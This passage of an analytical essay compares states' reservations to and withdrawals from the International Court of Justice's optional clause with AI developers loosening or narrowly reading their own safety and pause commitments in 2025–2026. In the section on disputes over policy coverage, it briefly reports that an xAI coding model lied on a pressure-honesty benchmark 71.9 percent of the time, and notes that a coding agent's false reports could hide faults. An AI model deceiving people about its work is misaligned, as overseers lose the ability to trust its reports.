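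In both cases, the withdrawal did not affect the result, but it protected the two governments against later suits under the optional clause and let them show their displeasure.

Colombia tried to withdraw its declaration on 5 December 2001, and Nicaragua sued it the next day over islands and a maritime boundary in the Caribbean. The declaration contained no notice period, so Nicaragua could argue that Colombia owed it reasonable notice and that one day was even less reasonable than three. The Court never had to decide this because both countries belonged to the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty in which Latin American states accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes with one another. The Pact gave the Court jurisdiction over most of the case.

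After losing on jurisdiction in November 1984, the United States announced the following January that it would take no further part in Nicaragua's case. On 7 October 1985, it gave notice that it was terminating its declaration. This time it observed the six-month notice period, so the termination took effect in April 1986. The Court could still decide the case because it had begun while the declaration was in force, and in June it ruled against the United States on most of Nicaragua's claims.

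Ende (1986), in *Reaccepting the Compulsory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, reports the State Department's reasons for leaving: it thought that the existing American reservations gave too little protection, that the United States had been unable to use its acceptance to bring other states before the Court, and that the Court's membership was essentially hostile to American interests. The United States was partly responsible for its trouble suing other states, because any state it sued could invoke the American Connally reservation against it.

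Ende considered the withdrawal unwarranted and proposed that the United States return with new reservations, including procedural ones, that would address its objections. This would have kept some disputes within the Court's reach. But if the government really believed that the judges were biased, it probably would not have trusted them to interpret the new reservations. The United States has not made another declaration under the optional clause.

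### What a notice period achieves

Nicaragua's first case against Colombia ended on 19 November 2012. The Court confirmed that the disputed islands belonged to Colombia but gave Nicaragua a large area of the surrounding sea. Eight days later, Colombia denounced the Pact of Bogotá. The Pact requires one year's notice, and Nicaragua used the year to file two more cases. The first, on 16 September 2013, claimed a continental shelf farther out to sea. The second, on 26 November, alleged that Colombia was violating Nicaragua's rights in the waters it had just won. Colombia's membership ended the next day.

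Colombia argued that its exit took effect immediately for any case brought after it gave notice. The second paragraph of the Pact's article on denunciation protects proceedings begun before notice, and Colombia inferred that later ones were unprotected. The Court rejected this reading in 2016 because it would have left most of the Pact without effect during the one-year notice period, when the treaty was supposed to remain in force. The Court then heard both cases. In 2022 it found that Colombia had violated Nicaragua's rights in Nicaraguan waters, and in 2023 it rejected Nicaragua's claim to additional continental shelf.

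The table shows how long the plaintiff took to sue after each of four of these changes. "Yes" means the suit would have been filed in time if the change had required the notice shown.

| Change | Days from change to suit | No notice | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, April 1984 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, May 1994 | 322 | No | No | Yes |
| Colombia, December 2001 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
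| Colombia, November 2012: first suit | 293 | No | No | Yes |
| Colombia, November 2012: second suit | 364 | No | No | Yes |

Six months' notice gave Nicaragua ample time in 1984, because the events it complained of had already happened and its application was almost ready. The same notice period would not have helped Spain after the seizure of the Estai, because Canada's new reservation would have taken effect in November 1994, four months before Canadian officers boarded the ship. A year's notice would have given Spain until May 1995 to file.

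These comparisons assume that the plaintiffs would have sued on the same dates, which is doubtful. Nicaragua probably filed its last case on 26 November 2013 because the deadline was close. If the deadline had been in May, it might well have sued that month, with fewer months of Colombian conduct to complain about. Spain might also have tried to challenge the Canadian law before Canada enforced it, although the Court would first have had to find that the two countries already had a dispute.

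A notice period also gives the departing state time to plan. Canada could have got around even a year's notice by waiting until June 1995 to board the Estai, but it would have had to leave the fish stocks unprotected until then.

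## How AI developers have revised their own commitments

An AI developer that wants to avoid a foreseeable pause only has to publish a new version of its safety policy, whereas a state trying to avoid a foreseeable lawsuit has to deposit a new declaration and may have to wait out a notice period first. Several developers have loosened their policies in this way since 2025. In other cases, a developer has kept the wording and argued that it did not cover the model it wanted to release.

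### Anthropic removes its commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy a model that could do catastrophic harm until its safeguards made the risks acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the day the company announced it, and no longer contains that commitment. As GovAI notes, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had in place, and it promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. But it moved more demanding measures for future models, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, into its recommendations for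 the whole industry. Anthropic had also promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, the company would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It dropped that threshold and now only recommends a similar explanation at a higher one.

GovAI also points out that Anthropic has changed its starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. In effect, Anthropic replaced a release clause with matching clauses.

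Version 3.1 followed on 2 April. According to Anthropic's revision log, the new text clarifies that the company may pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate".

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its policy. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company would find it very hard to meet the policy's requirements at higher levels of capability. Anthropic could have defined those requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It chose instead to rewrite it "before we reach these higher levels".

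According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification was a collective-action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards and its rivals did not, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

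This argument explains why a promise to pause should be conditional, but Anthropic's promise already was. A footnote added in 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the footnote when necessary. GovAI considered this option and thought it worse, because Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. But Anthropic has much of the same incentive under the new policy, because it can justify a dangerous model partly by arguing that the model adds little to the risk from other developers.

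Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed an escape clause for such commitments in 2024, had since joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. One of his main objections to the old policy was that it discouraged honest testing. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, based on the Midas Project's tracking of safety policies, quotes him as writing that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

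He also argued that nobody knows enough to write a good rule in advance about when to stop, so a company that binds itself may later have to do something that seriously harms it and makes nobody safer. In his view, a pause by Anthropic alone would currently look alarmist and help its rivals recruit and raise money.

Karnofsky doubted that developers were in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. But a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, just as B in the earlier example does best by proceeding while A waits. This is a good reason not to pause unconditionally, but it doesn't settle whether these rivals would accept a conditional promise.

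### Whether the old policy was binding

Anthropic's policy had always allowed for revision, and the company calls it a "living document". Critics reply that Anthropic employees had described it as a much firmer commitment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the evidence for this claim.

In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear". He quoted the commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Hubinger now says he was describing where the lines were, and never claimed that they would not move. His words allow this reading, but the critic's complaint was about when Anthropic would actually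 pause, which depended on whether the lines would move.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to drop them. Outsiders cannot easily check his account. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that much of the original text and many employees' statements had "presented a much more ironclad view of these commitments". He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. Because Thomas supports the new policy, his admission is probably the best evidence that outsiders had not simply misread the old one. He also accepted that the old policy had played some part in recruiting people concerned about safety, but he believed that such policies were meant to make regulation more likely, not to prevent it.

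The Court held France to its leaders' public promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests. Those leaders had the authority to speak for France, whereas it is much less clear that a researcher arguing on a forum speaks for Anthropic.

Some of the critics agreed with the decision itself. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account for breaking a promise. Thezvi took a similar view and credited Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, which he considered much better than silently changing the policy right before a release.

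The public still learned of the change only on the day it took effect. According to Thomas, many employees had been able to follow early discussion of a new approach since January 2025, and to read drafts close to the final text for at least three months before publication.

### The security standard of May 2025

An earlier change came much closer to a release. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed Anthropic's level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, roughly meaning employees who had or could request access to the systems that process model weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied level 3.

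Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to be confident of stopping such employees before it could say that it met the standard. The timing suggests that it was not confident, but does not prove it. Anthropic may have read the wording closely only because the release was approaching, and decided that the original standard was unrealistic for any company. In its 2026 announcement, the company counted level 3 among the policy's successes because it had proved feasible to implement, although the security standard had been narrowed by then.

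### Changes at other developers and the July 2026 index

OpenAI added its adjustment clause in April 2025. Its first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, with no exception for cases where a rival was careless. OpenAI presented the new clause as preparation in case a rival acted carelessly, and did not name any company that already had.

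The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" as their models approached danger thresholds. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index grades nine companies based on the judgements of seven outside experts, who reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June.

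The institute reported that reviewers thought these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* attributed this view to the panel. In the index's detailed findings, however, the phrase comes from one reviewer, who was writing only about Anthropic. The criticism of the other three companies also comes from a single reviewer, who thought that OpenAI had rolled back commitments by adding its clause on competitors, Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta had backslid on its own commitments.

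The evidence is stronger for some of these companies than for others. Anyone can compare Anthropic's old and new wording. OpenAI has weakened its commitment but not removed it, because its framework still provides for halting development at the Critical level. Meta replaced its framework on 7 April 2026 and broadened its "Critical" category, which now includes any model whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Previously, a model had to "uniquely enable" one. Meta could still have weakened what it must do when a model reaches the category, but the findings do not include the wording that changed.

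The index's reviewers saw a weakness in "all the developers": "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". The institute warned that this encourages a race to the bottom. It recommended that Anthropic reverse its retreat on pausing and that Google DeepMind do the same. Even so, the reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework an average grade of B-minus, the highest of the nine, which suggests that they valued the rest of its policy.

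Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the index, saying that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates Anthropic's change. Anthropic's policy allows it to proceed without a strong argument that a model is safe, but the company has not announced a plan to release models it knows to be unsafe. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and several panel members share its concerns.

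### Disputes over what a policy covers

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) among the requirements at that level. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but called the wording ambiguous and said it had intended these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and another critic, Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

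OpenAI also said it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the safeguards are therefore mandatory only when a model has an ability that the company cannot reliably detect.

Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google later said it had carried out further safety evaluations.

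A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, but the evidence is circumstantial.

**xAI's honesty threshold.** xAI published a full risk framework on 20 August 2025 with an unusually precise limit: it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, which tests whether a model will say things it does not believe when pressured. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

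Honesty matters in a coding agent, even if programmers care less than other users about whether a model is honest in conversation. The agent reports on its own work, and a false report could hide a serious fault. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts as an agent.

xAI's framework also contained a more general way out. The Future of Life Institute quotes a passage in which xAI wrote that the benefits of deploying a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI could have relied on this openly. By arguing instead that the threshold did not apply to coding models, it left outsiders to guess which other models might be exempt. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

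### Amending, reading narrowly and breaking

These episodes can be sorted by whether the policy in force on the day of a release prohibited that release. If the developer had already changed the policy to allow the release, it amended its promise. If the policy's wording can plausibly be read to allow the release, the developer read its promise narrowly. Otherwise, it broke its promise. Critics often describe all of these episodes as broken promises.

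| Date | What the developer did | Kind | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | xAI published its full framework six months after its deadline under the Seoul commitments | Broken | None |
| April 2025 | OpenAI added a clause on careless rivals | Amended | OpenAI's general explanation; no rival named |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrowed its security standard | Amended | Timing only |
| August 2025 | xAI released a coding model that exceeded its honesty limit | Read narrowly, or broken if the limit covered every model | xAI's explanation |
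| February 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards | Read narrowly | OpenAI's explanation |
| February 2026 | Google relied on old evaluations for Deep Think | Read narrowly, or broken if it ran on a new model | Google's explanation, which its next release put in doubt |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removed its commitment to pause | Amended | Detailed reasons from Anthropic and Karnofsky |

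On this test, Anthropic did not break its policy in February 2026. The complaint is that it broke a different promise, not to abandon the policy when keeping it hurt the company. The evidence for that promise is mostly statements by employees. Some also comes from the first version of the policy, which, according to thezvi, set a higher bar for changing commitments than Anthropic later applied.

Amending a policy is the closest equivalent to a state's timed reservation. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment resembles Canada's 1994 reservation. Canada deposited its reservation before it had seized any ship and explained it openly, and Anthropic removed the commitment before it reached the higher thresholds and gave its reasons. Anthropic's May 2025 change looks more like an attempt to avoid a particular case, since the company was about to apply the standard it narrowed. But Canadian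 ministers told Parliament what their reservation was for, and no comparable statement shows that Anthropic changed its standard because it could not meet the old one.

A developer that reads its policy narrowly is more like a state arguing that a dispute falls within an existing reservation. When Canada argued this after seizing the Spanish fishing vessel Estai, Spain could contest Canada's reading, and the International Court of Justice decided what the reservation meant. OpenAI, Google and xAI each decided for themselves what their policies meant and released their models.

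## Whether reservations weakened the Court or kept states in it

Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their safety commitments within three years of first publishing them. Their record is too short to show whether a commitment that is easy to escape is worth having, but states have accepted the Court's jurisdiction on similarly escapable terms for about a century. Critics say that reservations and quick withdrawals left the optional clause with little force, while defenders say that far fewer states would have joined without them.

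### How many states accept the Court's jurisdiction

*Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) gives the number of declarations in force at several dates. The last row of the table comes from *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026), which reports that Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the total to 75.

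| Year | States accepting | States eligible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 42 | 49 | 86% |
| 1955 | 33 | 80 | 41% |
| 1979 | 45 | 155 | 29% |
| 1993 | 56 | 186 | 30% |
| 2009 | 67 | 192 | 35% |
| 2019 | 74 | 193 | 38% |
| 2026 | 75 | 193 | 39% |

These totals may be off by one or two. In 2005, for example, Djibouti made a five-year declaration that was still on the Court's list in 2019.

The 1934 share is inflated because it counts only states that had joined the old Permanent Court, which the United States had not. Several states later let their declarations lapse as war approached. But reservations can hardly explain why the share was so much higher in 1934, because states were already making them. The Netherlands made the first substantive one in 1921, and Britain and its dominions excluded disputes with one another in 1929.

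Most of the later fall came from the arrival of new states. Between 1955 and 1979, declarations increased by 12 while eligible states increased by 75, largely through decolonisation. Many new states were wary of limiting the sovereignty they had just won. Some also lost confidence in the Court after 1966, when it dismissed a case about South West Africa, now Namibia, because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The communist states stayed out for the whole period.

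This history fits neither side's argument well. It doesn't show that reservations drove states away, but most of the new states stayed out even though they could have joined with any reservations they liked. Since 1979 the trend has reversed, with 30 more declarations and only 38 more eligible states.

Acceptance also varies greatly by region, although the rules on reservations are the same everywhere. In 2019, 21 of the 29 states in the UN's Western European group accepted the Court's jurisdiction, compared with 8 of 55 in the Asia-Pacific group. Vermeer and Akande suspect that states follow their neighbours. For example, Poland accepted jurisdiction in 1990, and other formerly communist states soon followed.

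Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain still accepts the Court's jurisdiction under the optional clause. France and the United States withdrew after other states sued them. The People's Republic of China rejected its predecessor's declaration in 1972. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever made one, although Mikhail Gorbachev expressed interest in the late 1980s in accepting jurisdiction jointly with the other permanent members.

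The freedom to make reservations has therefore not kept the most powerful states in. Guy Ladreit de Lacharrière, the French Foreign Ministry's legal adviser, explained that France did not simply add new reservations after the nuclear tests cases because another state can still sue a country with a heavily reserved declaration, and the Court may issue interim orders before it decides whether a reservation applies. A country with no declaration avoids this, unless a treaty gives the Court jurisdiction.

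### Predictions of decline

Humphrey Waldock wrote about the decline of the optional clause in 1955, when the number of declarations had fallen from 37 to 33 in two or three years. He doubted that states were deeply committed to the Court if they kept the right to withdraw immediately. He also thought members were vulnerable, since a state outside the system could join at any time and sue one of them. He warned that the whole system would suffer if states joined to bring a single case and then left.

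Although Waldock was a leading pessimist, he thought the right reservation could make it safer for states to belong. His remedy was a reservation against suits by states that had only recently joined. Britain soon adopted it, and by 2019 it appeared in 25 declarations.

His fear of states joining for a single case has mostly not come true. Vermeer and Akande name ten states that sued soon after making a declaration, from Portugal in 1955 to the Marshall Islands in 2014. Only Nauru and Serbia, Yugoslavia's successor, later left, and none of the other eight quickly narrowed its declaration. Those eight may have stayed because they liked the Court, because leaving would have looked opportunistic, or out of inertia.

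The pessimists' case looked strongest just after the United States left. Ende reports that Scott and Carr argued for abolishing the optional clause in *The Case for Closing the Clause*, a 1986 conference paper published in 1987. Guechi (1988), in *Reservations to the Acceptance of the Compulsory Jurisdiction of the International Court*, also concluded that compulsory jurisdiction had declined, both in the states and in the disputes it covered, but saw some grounds for optimism.

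There was no general exit after the United States left. Israel withdrew in the same year, and El Salvador let its declaration expire in 1988. But between 1990 and 2019, 26 states accepted the present Court's jurisdiction under the clause for the first time, while only Nauru, Colombia and Serbia left. The Nicaragua judgment may have helped by showing smaller states that the Court would rule against a superpower. However, most of the growth came years later, and nine of the 26 were eastern European states that were free to join only after the Cold War ended.

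Growth has slowed since then. By Penny's count, Equatorial Guinea and Iran were the only states without an existing declaration to join in the decade before Iceland did. Both accepted jurisdiction only over disputes about the immunities and privileges of states, their property or their officials. Iran sued Canada over state immunity the day after accepting jurisdiction.

### What states exclude

In 2019, 58 of the 74 declarations, or 78 percent, had at least one substantive reservation. Most of the 16 without one came from smaller states in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. The table shows how many declarations contained each of the main kinds of reservation.

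| Excluded disputes | Declarations |
|---|---|
| Disputes the parties have agreed to settle in another way | 44 |
| Disputes from before a certain date | 32 |
| Suits by states that joined very recently or only for one case | 25 |
| Domestic matters, usually as defined by international law | 22 |
| Armed conflict and military matters | 16 |
| Land or sea boundaries | 12 |
| Fishing, marine pollution and marine research | 10 |
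| Domestic matters, as judged by the state itself | 5 |
| Multilateral treaties, unless other parties to the treaty join the case | 5 |

The most common reservations do the Court fairly little damage. One kind excludes disputes that states have agreed to settle elsewhere, such as trade disputes that two states have agreed to take to a specialised tribunal, and it makes sense to keep those away from the Court. Another kind excludes matters that are domestic under international law, which changes almost nothing because the Court would have no jurisdiction over them anyway.

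But the count gives every reservation equal weight, and some of the rarer ones exclude the disputes that matter most. In 2017 Pakistan excluded "all matters related to the national security" of the country, and India added a similar exclusion in 2019. Rosalyn Higgins, then the Court's president, complained in 2008 that some reservations were so skilfully drafted that they reduced a state's acceptance to "almost nil".

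Self-judging reservations have nearly disappeared. Vermeer and Akande counted five in 2019 and Bazanth counted four in 2022, the difference being Liberia's. No state has written a new one since the Philippines in 1972. States have found another way to get much the same control, though the decline in these reservations is often taken as good news for the Court.

By 2019, 41 declarations allowed the state to withdraw immediately, and four more allowed it to add reservations immediately. Immediate withdrawal has become the norm, appearing in 21 of the 25 declarations made since 2000. In 2017, Britain combined the right to change its declaration immediately with a requirement that other states give six months' warning before suing it. Latvia adopted the same combination in 2019, Canada in 2023 and Germany in October 2025. Poland also requires the warning, but its own changes take six months to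 take effect, so it cannot use the warning period to escape a suit.

Penny argues that Canada's acceptance is now compulsory in name only, because Canada can decide case by case whether to let a suit proceed. A self-judging reservation gives a state nearly the same choice. The main difference is that Canada must publicly change its declaration each time, which would draw attention to its doubts about its legal position. The decline of self-judging reservations is therefore weak evidence that states have made firmer commitments.

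### How often a reservation has defeated a case

States had brought 150 cases to the Court by December 2019. In 111 of them, one state sued another based on consent given in advance. In 53 of those, the suing state relied on the optional clause, sometimes along with a treaty. The Court upheld its jurisdiction under the clause in 24 of the 53. The other 29 include cases that plaintiffs withdrew and cases that the Court decided without ruling on the clause, so not all of them were rejections.

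The Court applied a reservation in at least six of the 53 suits. Penny names four: Britain's against Iran over oil, France's against Norway over its loans, Spain's against Canada over fishing, and Pakistan's against India over an aircraft shot down in 1999. India relied on a reservation excluding disputes with Commonwealth members. Pakistan objected that India had aimed it solely at Pakistan, but the Court held that it had to apply the reservation whatever India's reasons. The other two are Yugoslavia's suits against Spain and Britain over the NATO bombing of 1999. Both defendants successfully relied on reservations excluding suits by states that had only recently accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

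Six out of 53 is about 11 percent, and only Norway's victory depended on a self-judging reservation. A state may also succeed with a reservation and still lose the case. In Nicaragua's case, an American reservation about multilateral treaties prevented the Court from applying the UN Charter, but the Court ruled against the United States under customary international law.

These figures probably understate the effect of reservations, because a state is unlikely to sue when a reservation clearly covers the dispute. As Penny points out, nobody can know how many claims states have abandoned for this reason.

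Recent cases are better evidence for the pessimists, because states kept bringing cases to the Court but almost stopped using the optional clause to do so. Of the 40 cases that states brought on the basis of advance consent between 2000 and 2019, 16 relied on the clause. But the last 13 of the 40, brought from 2016 onwards, all relied on a treaty, and only one of them also relied on the clause.

### Why an exit can make a promise possible

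Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner developed the defenders' theory for trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, governments that have promised to keep trade barriers low sometimes face political pressure to raise them that they could not have foreseen. An escape clause lets a government raise barriers temporarily if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. The clause makes the agreement easier to reach and more likely to last. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause so often that the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, they hardly ever use the clause, and the agreement is more likely to break down under pressure.

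Suppose, using invented numbers, that two parties promise each other restraint for ten years. Each party gains 5 each year the other keeps its promise. By breaking its own promise, a party could gain 3 in each of nine ordinary years and 40 in one emergency year. It uses the escape clause whenever the gain exceeds the penalty for using it. That penalty might be damage to its reputation, which would not compensate the other party.

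With no agreement, each party does as it likes and gets 67 over the ten years (9 × 3 + 40). The table shows what each would get under an agreement, depending on how much a party must give up to escape.

| Cost of each use | When a party uses the clause | Total for each party | Worth joining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every year | 67 | No difference |
| 5 | Emergency only | 80 | Yes |
| 20 | Emergency only | 65 | No |
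| 50 | Never | 50 | No |

At a cost of 5, each party gets 45 from the other's nine years of restraint and a net 35 from its own emergency. At a cost of zero, the promise changes nothing. At a cost of 50, both parties would keep the promise every year, but neither would make it, because the emergency is worth too much to give up. In this example, the agreement works for any cost between 3 and 18.

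A party needs an exit only if its emergencies are serious enough. If the emergency were worth 10 instead of 40, each party would get 37 without an agreement and 50 from one with no exit, so both would sign. A state that demands an exit may be telling the truth about what it fears or may prefer a weaker promise, and the other side often cannot tell which.

The theory fits some parts of the optional clause better than others. A reservation about sea boundaries permanently narrows the promise, and the state faces no further penalty for using it apart from the effect of reciprocity, so it isn't really an escape clause in the theory's sense. The right to withdraw or amend immediately is closer to the model, because the state must act publicly when the occasion arises and may suffer politically for it. But nobody agreed on that penalty in advance, and it may be very small for a government whose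 voters do not care about the Court.

Australia's record suggests that escaping a suit is at least sometimes politically damaging. Australia changed its declaration in 1954 to avoid a Japanese suit over pearl fishing, and again in 2002, partly to avoid a suit by East Timor. In between, Nauru sued it over phosphate mining and Portugal sued it over East Timor. According to an account cited by Vermeer and Akande, the Australian government knew that both suits were coming and chose not to change its declaration. Perhaps it thought escaping those suits would do too much political damage, though a government that believed in the Court would have behaved the same way.

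Research on human rights treaties also suggests that escape clauses work best where governments have something to lose. *Emergency and Escape* (2011), by Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss, examines states of emergency between 1976 and 2007 and the formal notices governments gave when they suspended some of their treaty duties. Democracies with strong courts were especially likely to give notice. The study attributes this to their need to show voters and judges that the suspension was lawful and temporary. A government that can violate rights at home without consequence has little reason to use the clause.

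### Treaties that are harder to leave

If states need an easy exit before they will accept the Court's jurisdiction, stricter agreements should attract fewer states. The Revised General Act of 1949 is a good comparison because it also offers general jurisdiction over legal disputes to any state that wants it. It allows only three classes of reservation and renews automatically every five years. A party can leave only at the end of a term, by giving six months' notice.

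The Revised General Act has eight parties, none of which has made a reservation. Seven of them also accept the optional clause. Its predecessor, the General Act of 1928, had 22 parties under the League of Nations, when the optional clause reached 42. Vermeer and Akande conclude that most states seem to need an "escape route" before they will accept jurisdiction this broad.

This is probably the best evidence for the defenders, but governments had little reason to sign the strict treaty when they could accept the Court's jurisdiction on easier terms under the optional clause. If the Revised General Act had been the only way to accept that jurisdiction, some of the states that now rely on the optional clause might have signed it.

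But the Pact of Bogotá shows that a group of states will sometimes accept broad jurisdiction without an easy way out. None of its 14 Latin American parties has a reservation limiting the Court's jurisdiction, even though leaving takes a year. In the two decades before 2019, states relied on the Pact in 14 applications, almost as many as relied on the optional clause. The Pact's members form only 91 pairs, whereas the 74 states under the optional clause form 2,701, so the Pact produced more than twenty times as many cases per pair. Some of the difference must come from geography, since neighbours have more boundaries and rivers to argue about than states on different continents.

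States also accept the Court's jurisdiction readily when it covers a single treaty. Many such treaties let a state opt out of it when joining, but on average only about 20 percent of parties to the major ones do. A state that accepts jurisdiction and later changes its mind has to leave the whole treaty, which usually means giving up more than it would by withdrawing a declaration. The United States left the optional clause in the 1980s but has since faced several suits under treaties it had joined decades earlier. It denounced three of these treaties after the Court became involved, but too late to avoid the suits.

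Inertia may be part of the explanation, since a state has to opt in to the optional clause but has to opt out of the Court's jurisdiction under these treaties. The treaties' narrower subject matter probably also helps, because a government can guess what disputes a treaty on diplomatic immunity might produce. On the whole, states have accepted narrow jurisdiction that is hard to leave, but they have seldom accepted broad jurisdiction unless they could leave it easily.

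### What states would have accepted without reservations

At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which drew up the UN Charter, Australia proposed an exhaustive list of permitted reservations, but the conference rejected it. If the proposal had passed, researchers would now have eighty years of evidence about how many states accept the Court's jurisdiction when they cannot write their own exceptions.

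Individual decisions are hard to interpret without that evidence. In 1970 Canada could have withdrawn its declaration altogether, but it excluded disputes over fishing and marine pollution and stayed in for everything else. This shows that Canada preferred the reservation both to leaving and to staying and letting the United States sue. It doesn't show which of those Canada would have chosen if the reservation had been forbidden, so it can't establish that the reservation kept Canada in.

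The answer depends heavily on how many states would have joined if reservations had been barred, which is unknown. As a rough calculation, suppose only the 16 states that had no reservations in 2019 would have joined. They form 120 pairs, and the Court could hear any legal dispute within each. The actual 74 members form 2,701 pairs, but the Court can hear only some of their disputes. If every pair is equally likely to have a dispute, the actual system covers more disputes if the Court can hear more than 4.4 percent of those in an average pair (120 ÷ 2,701). If 50 states would have joined without reservations, they would form 1,225 pairs, and the threshold would rise to 45 percent.

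## What differs when the parties are competing companies

In one respect, a self-judging clause does more harm among companies than among states. An AI developer that exempts itself from a pause while its rivals observe it may gain a lead they never close. A state that escapes a lawsuit seldom gets ahead of other states. Canada, for example, kept Spain's case over the Estai out of the International Court of Justice but gained no lasting advantage over Spain.

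### Speed

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a METR finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a developer that kept working while its competitors paused for six months would finish with models that could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as at the start (2^1.5). Its lead might be smaller in practice, since companies copy one another's methods and a paused company can continue any research the pause doesn't cover. It might also be larger if better models speed up research.

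The speed of AI development also makes later review less useful. The Court took two years, or six doublings (a factor of 64), to decide that it could not hear France's case over the Norwegian loans. A tribunal that took this long to review an AI developer's use of an escape clause would probably be ruling on an obsolete model. Unless someone can review the developer's finding within weeks, it is final in practice, even if the clause is not worded as self-judging.

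But speed also strengthens the argument for allowing some exit. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, an exit is useful against pressures that nobody could foresee, and a developer can hardly foresee what its rivals' models will do in a year. However, this argument supports an exit that carries a penalty, and a self-judging clause may carry none.

### Judging a rival

The Connally reservation let the United States judge its own affairs, but a developer that uses a release clause judges another company's conduct. That company has a reason to object and holds the best evidence of what it did. If OpenAI announced that it was lowering its safeguards because Anthropic had carelessly released a dangerous model, Anthropic could publish its test results and ask OpenAI to withdraw the claim.

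The accused company's ability to reply makes a release clause somewhat safer than the Connally reservation, as long as the developer has to name the rival and publish its reasons. But the accused company might prefer to keep its security measures secret, and a careless one might not bother to reply. The check also fails for matching clauses, because a developer that says it lacks strong evidence about a rival has not accused that rival of anything.

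### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that no company can bear the consequences of pausing alone. That claim is one argument for making a promise to pause conditional.

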